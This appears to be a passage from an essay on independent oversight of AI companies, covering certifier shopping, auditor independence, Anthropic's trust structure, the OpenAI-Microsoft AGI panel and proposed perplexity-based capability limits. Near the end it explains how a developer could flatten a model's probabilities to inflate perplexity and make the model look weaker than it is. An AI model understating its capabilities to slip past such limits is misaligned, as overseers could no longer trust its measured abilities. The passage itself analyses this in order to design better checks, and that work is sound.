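The usual objection is that companies will shop for a lenient certifier. If five certifiers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, and their errors are independent, a developer that can apply to all five has a 41 per cent chance of approval (1 − 0.9⁵). This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because one certifier's mistake is enough for approval. Competition makes the problem worse if certifiers learn that strict ones lose customers. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage-backed investments they were selling.

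Ball's main safeguard is that the government would audit the certifiers and could revoke a negligent one's licence. Developers that had relied on its certificate would risk losing their legal protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer £5 million but has a 2 per cent chance of losing its licence. The developer is better off with a stricter certifier if the legal protection is worth more than £250 million to it, as it might well be for a large AI company. The threat of revocation works only if officials notice the leniency and are willing to act. They may hesitate if closing one certifier would leave half the industry without legal protection.

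*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a more direct remedy. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

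This is strong evidence that it matters who picks and pays an auditor. It applies only partly to AI, because a second inspector can remeasure the same chimney, whereas two evaluators may use different but reasonable tests for deception. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The six companies in the accord could adopt the other half of the Gujarat design immediately by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

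### Trustees and a panel on AGI

Some AI companies have tried to build a check into their own structure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. The idea is that directors will find it easier to put safety first if they are chosen by people with no stake in the profits.

According to Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which Fortune described in October 2026, a company belonging to the seven co-founders would hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. The founders would lose this control if fewer than three of them remained in that company for 90 days. Public shareholders would have almost no control. This would protect Anthropic from investors who want a quicker launch, but also from investors who might object to a reckless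 one.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have real power because they choose directors, and the board can replace the chief executive. But they do not rule on individual models. If they thought a release unsafe, they would have to persuade the board or gradually change its members, while a company can launch a model in a day. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Nobody outside Anthropic has a right to bring the trustees a complaint and get an answer. The trust could easily offer such a right by promising to hear any objection from METR before a launch.

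In October 2025 OpenAI and its investor Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Their earlier contract had left that declaration to OpenAI's board. Making it would have cut Microsoft off from later technology, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to do so. Under the new agreement, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research would depend on the panel's decision.

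On paper, this was a better check than most arrangements for judging whether a model is safe. Microsoft had reason to object, the panel would have been separate from both companies, and its verdict would have affected large sums of money. The check existed because a powerful business partner stood to lose from a false claim. The public had no part in it, though they could lose much more from a wrong judgement about such a system.

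OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technical progress, so the panel no longer has a purpose. OpenAI can still announce that it has reached AGI, but no contract with Microsoft now requires independent experts to confirm it.

### Can companies agree on what to measure?

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

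To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and notes the probability it assigns to each word that actually comes next. Suppose the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together they give 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p_N*, the formula is

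perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*).

A lower figure means better prediction. (Real models predict pieces of words, and split text up differently, so a fair comparison has to adjust for this.)

Perplexity has some advantages as a limit. It is a single number, it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model's answers, and it distinguishes between models that all score close to 100 per cent on ordinary tests. OpenAI has published figures for its models over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. A rival can question a number much more easily than an assurance that a model is not too powerful.

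Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much better at completing long programming tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan argued that a limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Several of 2026's worst incidents involved agents trained to complete tasks, so such a limit could shift effort towards the methods that most need watching.

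Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could make a model look weaker without weakening it. Suppose a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the rest thinly over many other words. Its perplexity is 2. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that the correct word gets only 25 per cent but still ranks first, the perplexity doubles to 4, yet anyone who always takes the model's top choice would get exactly the same text.

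These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but weaker reasons not to use it alongside other measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, because a company would then have to disguise several kinds of progress at once. Both companies also have a stake in which measure is chosen, since a limit will apply sooner to whichever company looks more advanced on that measure. METR has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could run the same hidden tests on both companies' models if they let it.

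An agreed measure would show when a company had reached a limit, but somebody would still have to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for it to go further. A company that judged its own safeguards could pass every limit by approving them.
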